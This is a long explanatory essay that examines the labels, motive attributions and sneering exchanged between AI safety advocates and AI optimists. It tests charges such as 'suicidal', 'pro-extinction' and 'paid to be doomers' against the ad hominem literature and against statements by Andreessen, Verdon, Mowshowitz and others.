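# Labels, sneering and deflection used by AI safety advocates against optimists

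## What counts as labelling, sneering and deflection, and who objects to it?

People who warn that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could end in catastrophe complain that their opponents call them cultists, profiteers or cranks instead of answering their arguments. Their opponents make much the same complaint, saying that the people warning about AI call them suicidal, greedy or unserious. Both complaints could be true. Whether the opponents' complaint holds up depends on what the people warning about AI wrote, whether it was accurate, and whether they also answered their opponents' arguments.

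### The two sides, and the people on neither

A *safety advocate* argues publicly that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, such as human extinction, and that companies or governments should slow, regulate or stop its development. An *optimist* argues publicly that the benefits of advanced AI far outweigh its risks, or that the extinction warnings are mistaken. Some optimists are *accelerationists*, who want to develop AI as fast as possible. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an accelerationist movement that began in 2022. A *successionist* would accept or welcome AI replacing humanity. *Doomer* is a common and usually hostile name for someone who thinks AI is likely to cause human extinction, though journalists now use it almost neutrally.

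In eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), the news agency AFP labelled leading figures in the debate as doomers or accelerationists. Its doomers include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the physicist Max Tegmark, who organised a 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity. Its accelerationists include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, and Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and considers their warnings overblown. Someone can think a danger is exaggerated without wanting to go as fast as possible, so a label that fits Andreessen may not fit LeCun.

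Many people belong to neither side. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) separates an "AI-Safety community", concerned with existential threats, from an "AI-Ethics community", concerned with what AI is already doing to people. A Prospect columnist made the ethics camp's case in 2024, asking readers to worry less about killer AIs and more about systems that use biased information to make decisions on criminal justice or welfare. Cautious people inside AI companies also fit neither side. AFP put Google, Microsoft and Amazon in a middle category, but it grouped Dario Amodei, co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, with the doomers, although his company sells the technology he warns about.

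People outside the two camps use labels too. The Prospect columnist used "TESCREAL", an acronym that the scholars Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres coined for a bundle of ideologies, from transhumanism to longtermism, that they regard as deeply problematic. The label covers both doomers and accelerationists.

### Two essays by Marc Andreessen

Much of what safety advocates object to appears in two essays that Andreessen published in 2023 on the website of his investment firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). In the June essay, "Why AI Will Save the World", he described the public conversation about AI as full of "hysterical fear and paranoia" and said who he thought was behind it. He wrote that economists see two kinds of people in reform movements and name them after the alcohol prohibition of the 1920s. In SiliconANGLE's (2023) summary, he uses "Baptists" for the missionaries of the moral panic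 and "Bootleggers" for those who take advantage of it.

In Andreessen's telling, the Baptists sincerely want reform, the Bootleggers want protection from competitors, and the resulting law serves the Bootleggers. His example is the banking reform after the 2008 financial crisis, which reformers sold as a remedy for banks that were "too big to fail" but which left those banks bigger. This is a respectable theory about regulation, and it doesn't require anyone to be lying about AI. But Andreessen stretched it when he wrote that anyone who draws a salary or a grant "to foster AI panic" is probably a Bootlegger too, and that professional safety researchers "are paid to be doomers".

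Andreessen also compared the movement to a cult. He listed Californian precedents, including Heaven's Gate and the Manson Family, then copied out Wikipedia's description of millenarianism, the belief in a coming transformation of society, adding references to AI in brackets. The comparison is weaker than he thought, because expecting a great change isn't enough to mark out a cult. Many people expect AI to transform society, including Andreessen himself, who wrote four months later that humanity was "poised for an intelligence takeoff".

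Advocates who cite the essay as name-calling in place of argument are only half right, because Andreessen also gave reasons. He conceded that "it isn't sufficient to simply identify the actors and impugn their motives", and argued that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and that it isn't alive, so it has no goals and can't want to kill anyone. He added that the extinction hypothesis is unscientific because nobody says what would falsify it. These reasons may be poor (a chess program pursues checkmate without being alive), but they are still reasons. He made the charge about salaried Bootleggers before giving them. "Paid to be doomers" and the cult comparison came afterwards, once he had said that he would normally not question people's motives.

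The second essay gives less ground for that defence. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) wrote that "we have enemies" and that they are "not bad people – but rather bad ideas". He listed names under which the enemy campaigns, including "existential risk", "sustainability", "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management". These targets are ideas, but a few paragraphs later he attributed to "our elites" a "nihilistic wish" for "fewer people, less energy, and more suffering and death". He also said that the people captured by the bad ideas suffer from *ressentiment*, a mixture of resentment, bitterness and rage.

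The line that advocates remember best is Andreessen's claim that slowing AI will cause deaths, and that deaths the missing AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". The claim about deaths deserves an answer, because people do die when a drug arrives late. But the word "murder" begs the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* entry uses the same word to illustrate this fallacy: everyone agrees that murder is wrong, so a person who calls capital punishment murder has assumed the conclusion under dispute. The two sides disagree about whether it is wrong to delay AI for the sake of safety, and calling the result murder assumes that it is. An advocate who called building AI murder would be making the same mistake.

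Fortune (2023) called both essays "largely concerned with bashing Andreessen's ideological opponents". That is too harsh on the June essay, which spends many paragraphs on jobs, wages and productivity, but it is about right for the closing part of the manifesto.

### Names for the moves

Four terms cover most of what people on either side complain about. A *label* is a word that both classifies and judges a person or group, such as "cult" or "suicidal". *Motive attribution* means explaining what someone says by what they stand to gain, as in "paid to be doomers", or by their psychology, as in *ressentiment*. *Dismissal* means treating a person or an argument as not worth answering. *Deflection* is the broadest term and covers any move that changes the subject from an argument to something else, such as the person making it. Sneering is a tone of contempt that can accompany any of the four,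 but it can also accompany a good argument, so rudeness alone is a poor guide to whether someone has avoided the argument.

These moves overlap, and people can deflect without insulting anybody. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) reports a complaint of this kind against safety advocates. Critics who favour "responsible development" say that talk of extinction diverts attention from nearer risks such as misinformation and disruption to jobs.

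### When it is fair to argue about the person

Philosophers call an argument directed at a person, instead of at the person's claim, an *ad hominem*. Introductory logic books typically treat it as a fallacy, but specialists are more lenient. Douglas Walton, a Canadian theorist of argument, held that it is a fallacy only when the fact about the person has no bearing on the claim. Hitchcock's *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy* goes further and denies that the fallacy exists. Walton's position is more useful here.

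*Personal attack in argumentation* (Walton, 2012) describes the *abusive* ad hominem as a direct attack on someone's character, motives or trustworthiness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of rejecting Thompson's plan for the wetlands because she was arrested last year for hunting without a licence. Her plan may be excellent even though she broke the law. The *circumstantial* ad hominem concerns the speaker's situation, and most often alleges that the view is supported by self-interest rather than evidence. For example, someone might dismiss industrialists' studies showing that pollution from their factories is within the legal limit because the findings serve the industrialists' interests, even though the studies may be sound.

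(The terminology varies. Krabbe and Walton (1993), in *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!*, prefer to keep "circumstantial" for charges of inconsistency, such as "you don't practise what you preach", and call the charge of self-interest the "bias" type. The wider sense, which covers both, is handier in a debate full of investors and salaried researchers.)

Both kinds have legitimate uses. Lawyers question witnesses' honesty and voters question candidates' integrity because trials and elections depend so much on trust. *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme* (Walton, 2010) gives a set of questions to ask about any attack on character: how good the evidence is, whether character matters to the kind of discussion under way, and whether the attacker concludes that the claim is false or only that the speaker's word should count for less. The last question matters most. If an investor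 says that he has seen a company's private safety tests and they were fine, his word is the evidence, and his shareholding is a good reason to discount it. If he sets out an argument that anyone can inspect, his shareholding is a reason to inspect it carefully, but it doesn't show whether the argument is sound.

Krabbe and Walton discuss a case that applies almost unchanged to AI. Wilma argues that people exaggerate the problem of acid rain, and Bob points out that she sits on the board of a coal company. If she had not mentioned this, they say, Bob has made a reasonable contribution, which shifts a burden onto Wilma to do more to be believed. But she can meet that burden, for instance by citing an investigation by an independent agency, and Bob must let her try instead of treating his remark as final.

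They also notice that Wilma can be accused of bias if she plays acid rain down, and of hypocrisy if she calls it a serious problem, since her company helps to cause it. They call this the Houtlosser Dilemma, after the scholar who pointed it out. People who work at AI companies face the same dilemma. An executive who says AI is safe can be dismissed as someone with a product to sell, while Amodei, who says it is dangerous, draws the charge of hypocrisy that eNCA records in the AFP guide. Since critics can make one accusation or the other whichever answer a person gives, the accusations don't show which answer is true.

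The most extreme form is *poisoning the well*, the claim that someone is so fanatical or dishonest that nothing they say can count. Walton's *Poisoning the Well* (2006) analyses it as a tactic to silence an opponent that violates their right to argue a question both parties had agreed to discuss. Scientific American gives the example of reminding people, before a film comes out, that its star Tom Cruise is a Scientologist, which has nothing to do with whether he can act. The word "cult" can be used this way against safety advocates, because a listener who accepts it has a reason to ignore every later reply. Calling an optimist "suicidal", or anyone "bought", could have the same effect.

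### Four checks

These ideas boil down to four checks that one can run on any remark, from either side:

1. Is the target a person or a claim?
2. Is the description accurate?
3. Does an answer to the argument come with it?
4. Would the speaker accept the same move in return?

Take an invented sentence of a familiar type: "He only says AI is safe because he invests in it."

The sentence targets a person, because after its first six words it discusses a man's reasons for saying something instead of the safety of AI. Given what Walton says about witnesses, that isn't enough to condemn it, so whether it is acceptable depends on the other checks.

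The sentence claims that he invests in AI and that this is the only reason he calls it safe. The first claim is much easier to establish, since public records or the man himself may confirm it. The second is about his motives, and implies that he would say something else if he had no money at stake. Evidence for it could come from what he said before he invested, or what he says about risky technologies in which he owns nothing. But someone who already believed AI to be safe and valuable would also have good reason to buy shares in it. The sentence would also be inaccurate if he said only that the risk is small and worth running, not that AI is safe.

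The speaker mentions money but doesn't answer the claim that AI is safe. If the speaker also explained why AI isn't safe, the remark about money would be an aside. Without that explanation, a listener who agrees with all of it still learns nothing about AI.

In the fourth check, the speaker imagines hearing, "You only say AI is dangerous because a safety organisation pays you." Andreessen makes this accusation with the phrase "paid to be doomers", and safety advocates generally resent it. An advocate could try to defend the difference, perhaps by arguing that a fortune distorts judgement more than a salary does. That would be a legitimate argument, but it would need evidence. Without such an argument, the advocate has to stop accusing optimists of speaking for money or accept the same accusation in return. Andreessen has the same problem, since he is a venture capitalist and tells readers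 to discount what people say when their income depends on it.

So the sentence does badly, though it contains a decent point. The critic could pass, even while being quite rude, with a version such as "He invests in AI companies, so I'd like to hear from somebody who doesn't, and the tests he cites don't cover the failures I'm worried about." This keeps the fact about money, drops the guess about his motives and gives him an argument to answer.

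### What researchers have counted

Most of the evidence about how safety advocates treat optimists comes from essays, posts, interviews and the replies to them. We can run the four checks on the exact words in these exchanges and establish that a particular person used a particular tactic, but not how common the tactic is, because people save and repeat the exchanges that made them angry. Nobody seems to have drawn a representative sample of the argument over extinction and counted which side insults the other more often.

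The closest evidence comes from a study of a related dispute, between supporters and opponents of AI. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities, dating from November 2022 to June 2026. Twenty-one of the communities are for supporting, opposing or arguing about AI, and the other four discuss AI in general. After discarding deleted and very short posts, they used a language model to label the rest as toxic or not, where toxic means rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive someone out of a discussion. They checked the model against 766 hand-labelled posts. It caught 79% of the toxic posts, and 73% of the posts it flagged were toxic.

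In the communities devoted to the conflict, 30.0% of posts were toxic, against 4.4% in the general ones. The comparison between the sides is less dramatic:

| Type of community | Toxic posts | Most common target of the toxic posts |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-AI | 35.6% | Anti-AI people (67.2%) |
| Anti-AI | 29.1% | Pro-AI people (46.5%) |
| Mixed | 24.7% | Both sides, about equally |

The gap between 35.6% and 29.1%, which appears to favour the anti-AI side, isn't statistically significant when each community counts as one observation, and a single forum for defenders of AI art supplied about 94% of the pro-AI posts. The safer reading is that communities set up for arguing are nasty whichever side runs them. The share of toxic posts also stayed about the same when a new image generator set off a controversy in March 2025, although the number of posts more than doubled.

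These findings may not carry over well to arguments about extinction. Most of the communities argue about AI-generated art and "slop", a word for low-quality AI output. AIDangers, the community whose name comes closest to the subject, supplied under 4% of the anti-AI posts. The researchers also looked only at opening posts, not at the comments, where much of the quarrelling may happen. Toxicity measures how rude a post is, so it would miss a polite suggestion that someone is paid to hold their views but would count a furious post full of good arguments.

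Koçak and her co-authors studied the arguments in the extinction debate rather than the insults. With the help of several language models, they analysed what guests said about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast from 2018 to March 2026. They then paired optimistic conclusions about extinction with pessimistic ones from other speakers and looked for the root of each disagreement, meaning a difference that would remain if the others were settled. Beliefs about cause and effect made up 40.1% of the roots, forecasts 25.7%, and differences over what is desirable 11.1%. They found that LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks that permanent control of a superintelligence is impossible, both regard extinction as unacceptable. The two men disagree about whether AI's abilities will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether anyone could recover from a failure.

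The guests on one podcast don't represent the whole debate, and the researchers make no claim about why anybody holds their views. Greed or despair could still influence a forecast. But these guests mostly disagree about things that evidence could in principle settle, and someone who attributes an opponent's forecast to greed still has to say what is wrong with the forecast.

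## Is it accurate to call AI optimists suicidal or pro-extinction?

Safety advocates sometimes call optimists or their actions suicidal, omnicidal or pro-extinction. These words mean different things. A suicidal person wants to die, or at least accepts it. An omnicidal person would kill everyone. Someone who is pro-extinction thinks the end of humanity would be good. A few accelerationists have publicly said something close to that. Most optimists haven't, because they don't expect AI to kill everyone.

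### Who uses the words

In the best-known example, Tegmark (2023) called the contest between nations to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) a "suicide race" that would benefit only the machine. He was responding to people who call the contest an arms race and conclude that America must push ahead or lose to China. Tegmark rejects that comparison because he thinks nobody, including the winner, would survive.

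In December 2023, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI and fears that it could kill everyone, went further than Tegmark, who had described a race. Mowshowitz made a claim about one man's beliefs, under the heading "Beff Jezos Advocates Actions He Thinks Would Probably Kill Everyone".

The label "pro-extinction" comes in good part from Torres, who also criticises the effective altruists and longtermists among whom many safety advocates started out. Jacobin (2025) reports that Torres finds "human extinctionist preferences" in the hopes of many Silicon Valley leaders, who look forward to digital beings replacing biological humans. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* applies "pro-extinctionist" to a group that it says includes Google's co-founder Larry Page. The article distinguishes the philosophical pessimists and radical environmentalists who favour extinction, and want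 no more creatures like us, from the technologists, who imagine a "posthuman" species taking our place. The label therefore covers both those who want fewer minds in the universe and those who want many more.

Forum commenters can be harsher than any of these writers. One commenter on Mowshowitz's 2024 post *On the Debate Between Jezos and Leahy* wrote that the right word for entities "most inclined towards growth" is "cancer". That remark shows one commenter's hostility, and Tegmark shouldn't be held responsible for it.

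### What the founders of e/acc wrote

The labels "suicidal" and "pro-extinction" should fit e/acc if they fit any group of optimists. Its founder, Guillaume Verdon, is a Canadian physicist who worked on quantum computing at Google and now runs the hardware company Extropic. He introduced the movement on Twitter in May 2022, posting anonymously as "Beff Jezos", according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. In a December 2023 interview, Fridman's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, he said he wrote its manifesto with another anonymous poster, Bayeslord.

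The pro-extinction charge comes from a sentence in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), which says e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". A substrate is what a mind runs on, which is brain cells for humans and might be silicon for machines. The notes contrast this position with transhumanism, which aims to improve human beings through technology, and describe Verdon as a post-humanist. They argue that consciousness will have to move to non-biological substrates to reach the stars, and that working directly on that move is one of the best ways to help civilisation grow.

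The reasoning starts from the physics of living things, which capture energy from their surroundings and use it to maintain and copy themselves. According to the notes, the laws of thermodynamics favour arrangements of matter that do this better, so over time the universe tends towards larger and smarter civilisations. Verdon concludes that we should help the process along, which he calls following the "will of the universe". A reader answered him with a story about a doctor who could treat your mother's cancer but declines because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the ecosystem. The story is unkind, but it shows that a process can be natural, even inevitable, without anyone having a reason to speed it up.

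However, the notes don't say that humans should die, and having no particular allegiance to something doesn't necessarily mean wanting it to end. They do say that keeping humanity in its current state would be a "recipe for catastrophic failure", and that we wouldn't exist if every earlier species had feared "evolutionary forks from itself". Most of those earlier species are extinct, so the comparison offers little reassurance that humans would survive.

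They also say there is "no need to worry" about "zombie" intelligences, meaning clever machines with no inner experience, because conscious ones will outcompete them. This is a guess, but it would be odd to offer it unless they thought a universe full of zombies would be bad. One reader of Mowshowitz's post argued that the first very capable machines probably won't be conscious, so if Verdon wants to preserve consciousness, he should be in less of a hurry to build them. This is a much better reply than calling him "pro-extinction", because it starts from something he says he values.

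### Mowshowitz's case against Verdon

Mowshowitz wrote his post after Forbes revealed Beff Jezos's identity. He began by attacking Forbes, arguing that nobody should expose a pseudonymous writer, even one whose policies you think are likely to kill you and everyone you love. He then said that Jezos supports things that he himself thinks are likely to cause all humans to die, is fine with that, and "believes that would be good, actually". Mowshowitz was "rather confident" that Jezos would accept this description.

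Calling Verdon suicidal or pro-extinction implies that he expects AI to kill everyone and that he approves. The tenets could be read as approving of that outcome, but they give no basis for saying he expects it, since they don't estimate how likely it is.

Mowshowitz relied partly on Yudkowsky, who had explained why he saw little to debate with Verdon. As Yudkowsky understood it, they agreed about which actions would lead to which outcomes, but Verdon called good an outcome that Yudkowsky called terrible. If this were right, they would disagree only about values and "pro-extinction" would be a fair description, but this account of Verdon's beliefs comes from his most famous opponent.

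One commenter complained that the post was incurious about Jezos's views and spent a lot of time on "what Yudkowsky thinks Beff thinks", then pasted in the tenets. Another passed on the opinion of a friend, who called it "horrifically disingenuous" to infer that someone is happy with a murderous AI merely because he has no loyalty to biology. On the friend's reading, e/acc assumes that markets will produce well-behaved AI by default, since exterminating humanity would be an enormous economic loss. That may be naive, but a person who believes it isn't in favour of extinction. A third commenter largely agreed, with some caveats, with a prediction quoted in the discussion that AIs of almost any design will "care about other sentient minds as ends in themselves". So at least one reader did disagree with Yudkowsky about the facts.

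The commenters had the stronger case in this exchange, although Verdon had made himself easy to misread. He told Fridman later that month that part of the movement's fun was leaving people "not sure if they're serious or not", and that as Jezos he made his own thoughts "a bit more extreme". By Mowshowitz's account, he had also backed out of a debate with the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and declined one with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Joking about his beliefs and avoiding debate made inaccurate summaries of his views likely, but they aren't evidence that he expected everybody to die.

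Mowshowitz limited the charge, citing surveys to estimate that "perhaps roughly 15%" of self-described e/acc supporters endorse the position. The estimate is rough, but if it is close to right, "pro-extinction" is inaccurate for most e/acc supporters, even though e/acc is the movement the label fits best.

### How Verdon answered

Fridman asked Verdon whether he worried that AI would replace humans. Verdon said that people would most likely augment themselves with AI and coexist with AI that isn't "anchored to anything biological". He allowed that humans might "dilute" themselves with a great many AI workers around. Fridman then raised Hendrycks's argument that natural selection favours AIs over humans and could end in our extinction. Verdon replied that people currently run the AIs they find useful, which selects for helpful ones, much as our ancestors turned wolves into dogs. The comparison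 is shaky, because the breeders remained in charge of the dogs, and safety advocates doubt that anyone would remain in charge of a superintelligence. But Verdon was still arguing that humans will survive, which he would have little reason to do if he wanted us gone.

Verdon refused to give a probability of doom. He said that people who offer one have brains that evolved to dwell on frightening futures, and that the world is too chaotic for anyone to work out the odds. He was more afraid of a government and a few companies monopolising AI. If nobody can work out the odds, Verdon can't know that they are low, yet in the same interview he said that physics makes the future "better and grander statistically", so he can fairly be accused of overconfidence. But because he denies that anyone can estimate the chance of doom, Mowshowitz was wrong to claim in his heading that Verdon thinks doom is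 probable.

Verdon did agree to debate Connor Leahy, a prominent safety advocate. Machine Learning Street Talk's *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer* (2024) lasts three hours and includes segments on whether to ban any technology, on growth versus value, and on the difference between what is and what ought to be. Mowshowitz took detailed notes and came away with a milder opinion. In *On the Debate Between Jezos and Leahy* he divides Verdon into a reasonable character he could happily work with, a bolder one who overclaims, and a caustic one who appears on Twitter. He accuses Verdon of switching between modest claims and much stronger ones, but finds that he, Verdon and Leahy have remarkably similar models of how the world works.

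A footnote to the post matters more for the extinction charge, though it is easy to miss. In it, Mowshowitz says Verdon admitted, at least once, that growth and capturing energy are not his only ultimate values. This corrects what Mowshowitz had written two months earlier, that Jezos "literally does think" growth must come at the expense of nearly everything else, even at the risk of human extinction, and that Jezos would endorse this statement.

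Verdon then behaved no better than his critics. Leahy had said during the debate that societies limit competition and that the state can use force to uphold those limits. On Twitter afterward, Verdon treated this as a call for violence. Mowshowitz thought Leahy had phrased it badly, but he rightly called the accusation nonsense. It implied that Leahy wanted people hurt, which is the kind of claim Verdon's defenders had objected to. A commenter under the post sensibly suggested that safety advocates on Twitter correct a bad argument against their opponents whenever they would correct the same argument against their friends.

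By mid-2026 Verdon was describing the human future more starkly. Hsu, a physicist and podcast host who shares much of his outlook, asked what he would say to people who feel that nothing could make up for the loss of humanity. Verdon said he understood the attachment, since evolution selects for it, but wanted a morality that doesn't depend on what a mind is made of. His message was "accelerate or die". He predicted that humans who stay exactly as they are will gradually lose out and disappear, while others redesign their genes or merge with machines, and that some minds will have no connection to humans at all. "I'm just at peace with all these paths happening," he said. He also said he wanted a "symbiotic outcome", and that none of this means "we have to leave our brains behind".

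Anyone who wants their great-grandchildren to be recognisably human has reason to dislike this. A safety advocate can accurately say that Verdon treats the survival of humans as we know them as optional. He may also count as a successionist under a broad definition, although he imagines the different paths coexisting. Calling him suicidal is still wrong, because he believes acceleration is how people survive.

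Verdon thinks safety advocates are the ones endangering civilization. He told Fridman that fear is "the civilization killer", and he told Hsu that people who obsess over AI doom make it more likely, and that a world which slowed down might lack the technology to stop an asteroid. The asteroid argument is poor, since civilization-ending impacts are so rare that a delay of some decades would add very little risk. But an advocate who hears it concludes that Verdon is mistaken about where the danger lies, not that advocates want to die, and Verdon could say the same when somebody calls him suicidal.

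### People who say they would accept our replacement

Some accelerationists speak much more plainly about humans being replaced. In *Debate with @lumpenspace (AI Accelerationist)* (2026), Liron Shapira, a safety advocate who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, questions a writer who goes by Lumpenspace and describes himself as being on "Team Intelligence". Lumpenspace puts the chance that AI leaves a universe without value at close to zero, and the chance that it leaves no biological humans at about 30%, probably within two generations. "I don't think that they will be eliminated," he says. "I just think they will be superseded." When Shapira asks by what year this would happen, Lumpenspace says he hopes it won't be too late.

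He argues that Australopithecus, an early relative of ours, would have found a modern city terrifying, and that we are glad no Australopithecus got to fix our values in advance, so we should not fix the values of whatever comes after us. He rejects the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. He thinks a superintelligence "will not have boring goals", such as filling the universe with paperclips, though it might build a world that looks horrible to us. When Shapira asks whether he means that we would judge the result to be bad and that it would be fine anyway, he answers, "I do think it's fine."

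The argument's weak point is that we came out of that history, so naturally we approve of it. Shapira makes a different objection. He says he could accept non-human descendants, such as people who had uploaded their minds to computers, but that successionists accept so many kinds of successor that they end up endorsing whatever conquers everything, even something as worthless as a cancer. He uses "cancer" to describe a possible future, and he gives a reason for the comparison.

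"Successionist" fits Lumpenspace exactly. "Pro-extinction" fits him loosely, because he would welcome a world without biological humans but expects it to contain more of value. "Omnicidal" doesn't fit, since a species can disappear without anybody killing its members, if they have few children or gradually turn into something else. Using "pro-extinction" loosely also creates a problem for advocates, because Shapira calls himself a transhumanist and would accept a future with no biological humans if the right digital ones took their place. If hoping for digital successors is enough to give a person extinctionist preferences, he comes close to having them too.

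It is hard to say how common successionism is. Hsu told Verdon that if "some ape-like thing" is still "running the show" in the far future, something will have gone badly wrong. That is a view about who should be in charge, and humans could lose power without going extinct. In a podcast post by Qureshi, Jasmine Sun recalls a man at a conference workshop who worried that "the monkeys" would still be running things after superintelligence arrives, and who thought AIs deserved a future more than people do. Sun doesn't believe this view is common inside the AI labs, though she thinks it makes conversations about safety harder. These are anecdotes, but together with Mowshowitz's rough 15%, they suggest that a real minority holds successionist views. Advocates can quote the people in that minority, but they need a person's own words before making such a serious charge against anyone else, including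 Larry Page.

### Optimists who think the risk is small

Most optimists hold nothing like these views. Andreessen argues that AI can't want to kill anyone. Koçak and her colleagues found that LeCun regards extinction as no more acceptable than Yampolskiy does. Even most e/acc supporters seem not to favor extinction. Doom Debates' *I Debated Beff Jezos and His "e/acc" Army* (2025) introduces a recording of a 2023 debate by saying that they consider superintelligence "unlikely to disempower humanity", because a disaster would break the rule that faster technology is always the best bet. The wording is slightly mocking, and it comes from an opponent with no reason to flatter them.

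Calling AI optimists suicidal is false, though calling them reckless could be accurate. A driver who overtakes on a blind bend wants to get home as much as anyone, and may be sure that the road is clear. A passenger who calls him reckless has to show that the bend is dangerous, which is the question worth arguing about, whereas calling him suicidal starts an argument about his state of mind that the passenger will probably lose.

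Some arithmetic helps explain why advocates use the stronger word. About 8 billion people are alive, so a 30% chance that everyone dies means 2.4 billion expected deaths, and a 0.1% chance means 8 million. These are averages, since in reality either everyone dies this way or nobody does. Suppose, for illustration, that building AI quickly would save 100 million people who would die if it were built more slowly, perhaps through earlier medicines. Those people are saved only if humanity survives, so the expected number saved falls as the risk of extinction grows.

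| Chance that AI kills everyone | Expected deaths | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | 50 million |
| 30% | 2.4 billion | 70 million |
| 1% | 80 million | 99 million |
| 0.1% | 8 million | 99.9 million |

The two columns are equal at a risk of about 1.2%. Shapira puts the chance that everyone is dead by 2050 at about 50%, and at that risk, building AI trades 4 billion lives for 50 million, which would be monstrous. An optimist who believes the bottom row thinks the same policy saves twelve times as many people as it kills, and may think delaying it is monstrous. They could have identical values and still disagree about the same data centre because they estimate the risk differently.

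An advocate who puts the risk of extinction at 30% is mistaken to infer that an optimist who goes ahead doesn't mind people dying, because the optimist acted on his own estimate of 0.1%. The inference combines the advocate's estimate with the optimist's decision, and attributes to him a motive that neither of them has. An advocate could reply that nobody honestly believes 0.1%, but that would be an accusation of dishonesty and would need its own evidence.

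The optimist still has serious objections to answer. Eight million expected deaths is a terrible toll, and the people who would die haven't agreed to the risk. The figure also leaves out everyone who would otherwise be born. If extinction also prevented the lives of 800 billion future people, a 0.1% risk would mean losing over 800 million expected lives, and the optimist's case would fail on his own estimate unless he could point to much larger benefits. Verdon does point to such benefits. He told Fridman that he felt a responsibility to the future humans whom a larger civilisation could support. An advocate can raise all of these objections without guessing at what the optimist wants.

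### When the word describes the policy

The best defence of "suicidal" is that it describes what people are doing rather than what they want. Historians call some cavalry charges suicidal even though the commanders fully expected to win, and a newspaper can call a tax plan political suicide without suggesting that the minister wants to lose office.

Tegmark's phrase "suicide race" is acceptable on these terms because it describes a race, in which every country can want to live, and because he gives an argument for it. He says that the danger comes from goals incompatible with human survival rather than from malice, that current methods of control are insufficient, and that developers should pause work on larger models until safeguards exist. A reader who thinks the methods of control are good enough can dispute that specific claim. Without the argument, the phrase would assume what it needs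 to prove, as Andreessen's "murder" does. An advocate who uses it also has to accept Verdon calling a pause suicidal, provided that he gives reasons too.

The defence fails when the label describes the people in the race rather than the race itself. Mowshowitz couldn't have used it for his heading, which is about what Jezos thinks. It doesn't justify "pro-extinction" either, because "pro" refers to what somebody favours, and a person can support a policy that leads to extinction by accident without favouring extinction.

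"Suicidal" comes closer to fitting some people who aren't optimists, such as an executive who says that AI might kill everyone and builds it anyway. The executive knowingly accepts a risk of death, but so does a patient who agrees to a dangerous operation because going without it seems worse, and we don't call the patient suicidal. If the executive's reason is that a less careful company would otherwise build it first, the useful reply is to ask whether that is true.

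## When is it fair to say that investors are in it for the money?

Greed is a more plausible explanation for optimism than a wish to die, and we can establish that investors have a financial stake in AI without guessing at their state of mind. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each, and says that the industry's executives and investors "stand to reap astronomical profits". So a safety advocate who says that an optimist has money at stake is often right. But this proves less than advocates tend to suppose, and critics can say something similar about the people who fund AI safety work.

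### How advocates make the charge

Advocates often aim the charge at companies rather than at individuals. The Pro-Human AI Coalition, whose founders include Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, says that a handful of corporations want to decide people's future "without any challenge to their bottom line". In August 2025, the journalist Shakeel Hashim wrote that a new industry-backed political group aimed to "throw obscene amounts of money at politicians to discourage AI regulation". He repeats the line in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). "Obscene" is an insult, but the rest of the line describes what the group does, and anyone can check that against its spending.

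Some advocates have made this charge against their own side. In March 2023, *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post* (Akash, 2023) shared a critique of OpenAI with effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Geoffrey Miller replied that they should set aside "our all-too-close ties to the AI industry" and treat companies that don't take extinction seriously as the real danger. Another reader agreed, and liked a comparison between OpenAI and ExxonMobil. That comparison fits OpenAI less well than it would fit a company that conceals a danger it knows about, because OpenAI's chief executive gives interviews about the danger.

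### Sinclair's razor

Advocates call the theory behind such remarks *Sinclair's Razor*, after the novelist Upton Sinclair, who observed how hard it is to make a man see a point when "his salary depends on his not understanding it". The entry under that name on LessWrong, a forum where many safety advocates write, uses the idea to explain disagreement. It considers someone who works in a related field, knows the subject deeply and still doesn't believe a claim whose supporting arguments ought to convince anyone who has thought about it enough. This person may be pretending not to believe it, or may have come to believe that it is false, so as not to disturb a comfortable position.

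Accusing someone of pretending is very different from accusing them of self-deception. Under the LessWrong post *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety*, a reader pointed out that nobody has to lie, consciously or otherwise, because a person can have "a big convenient cognitive blind spot". The entry's author replied that the definition was meant to include this. In the case of AI, a blind spot is a much better explanation than lying. An investor who privately expected AI to kill everyone would expect to lose his fortune along with his life, so greed gives him little reason to lie about the risk, though it could give him a strong reason not to examine it closely.

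The entry calls the razor a hypothesis, and it should stay one. The razor's first step is to assume that the arguments ought to convince people. The two sides of the extinction dispute disagree about exactly that, so an advocate who begins with the razor has already decided who is right. An optimist can use the same reasoning by starting from the claim that AI is safe and asking why a salaried safety researcher fails to understand it. Both also have to consider that the expert may know something they don't.

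A stake in AI also does not reliably stop people from seeing its dangers. Johnston (2026) reports in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that in July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of AI labs endorsed the idea of "pacing" the most advanced AI development. Their salaries depend on AI more directly than most investors' fortunes do.

### What a motive proves

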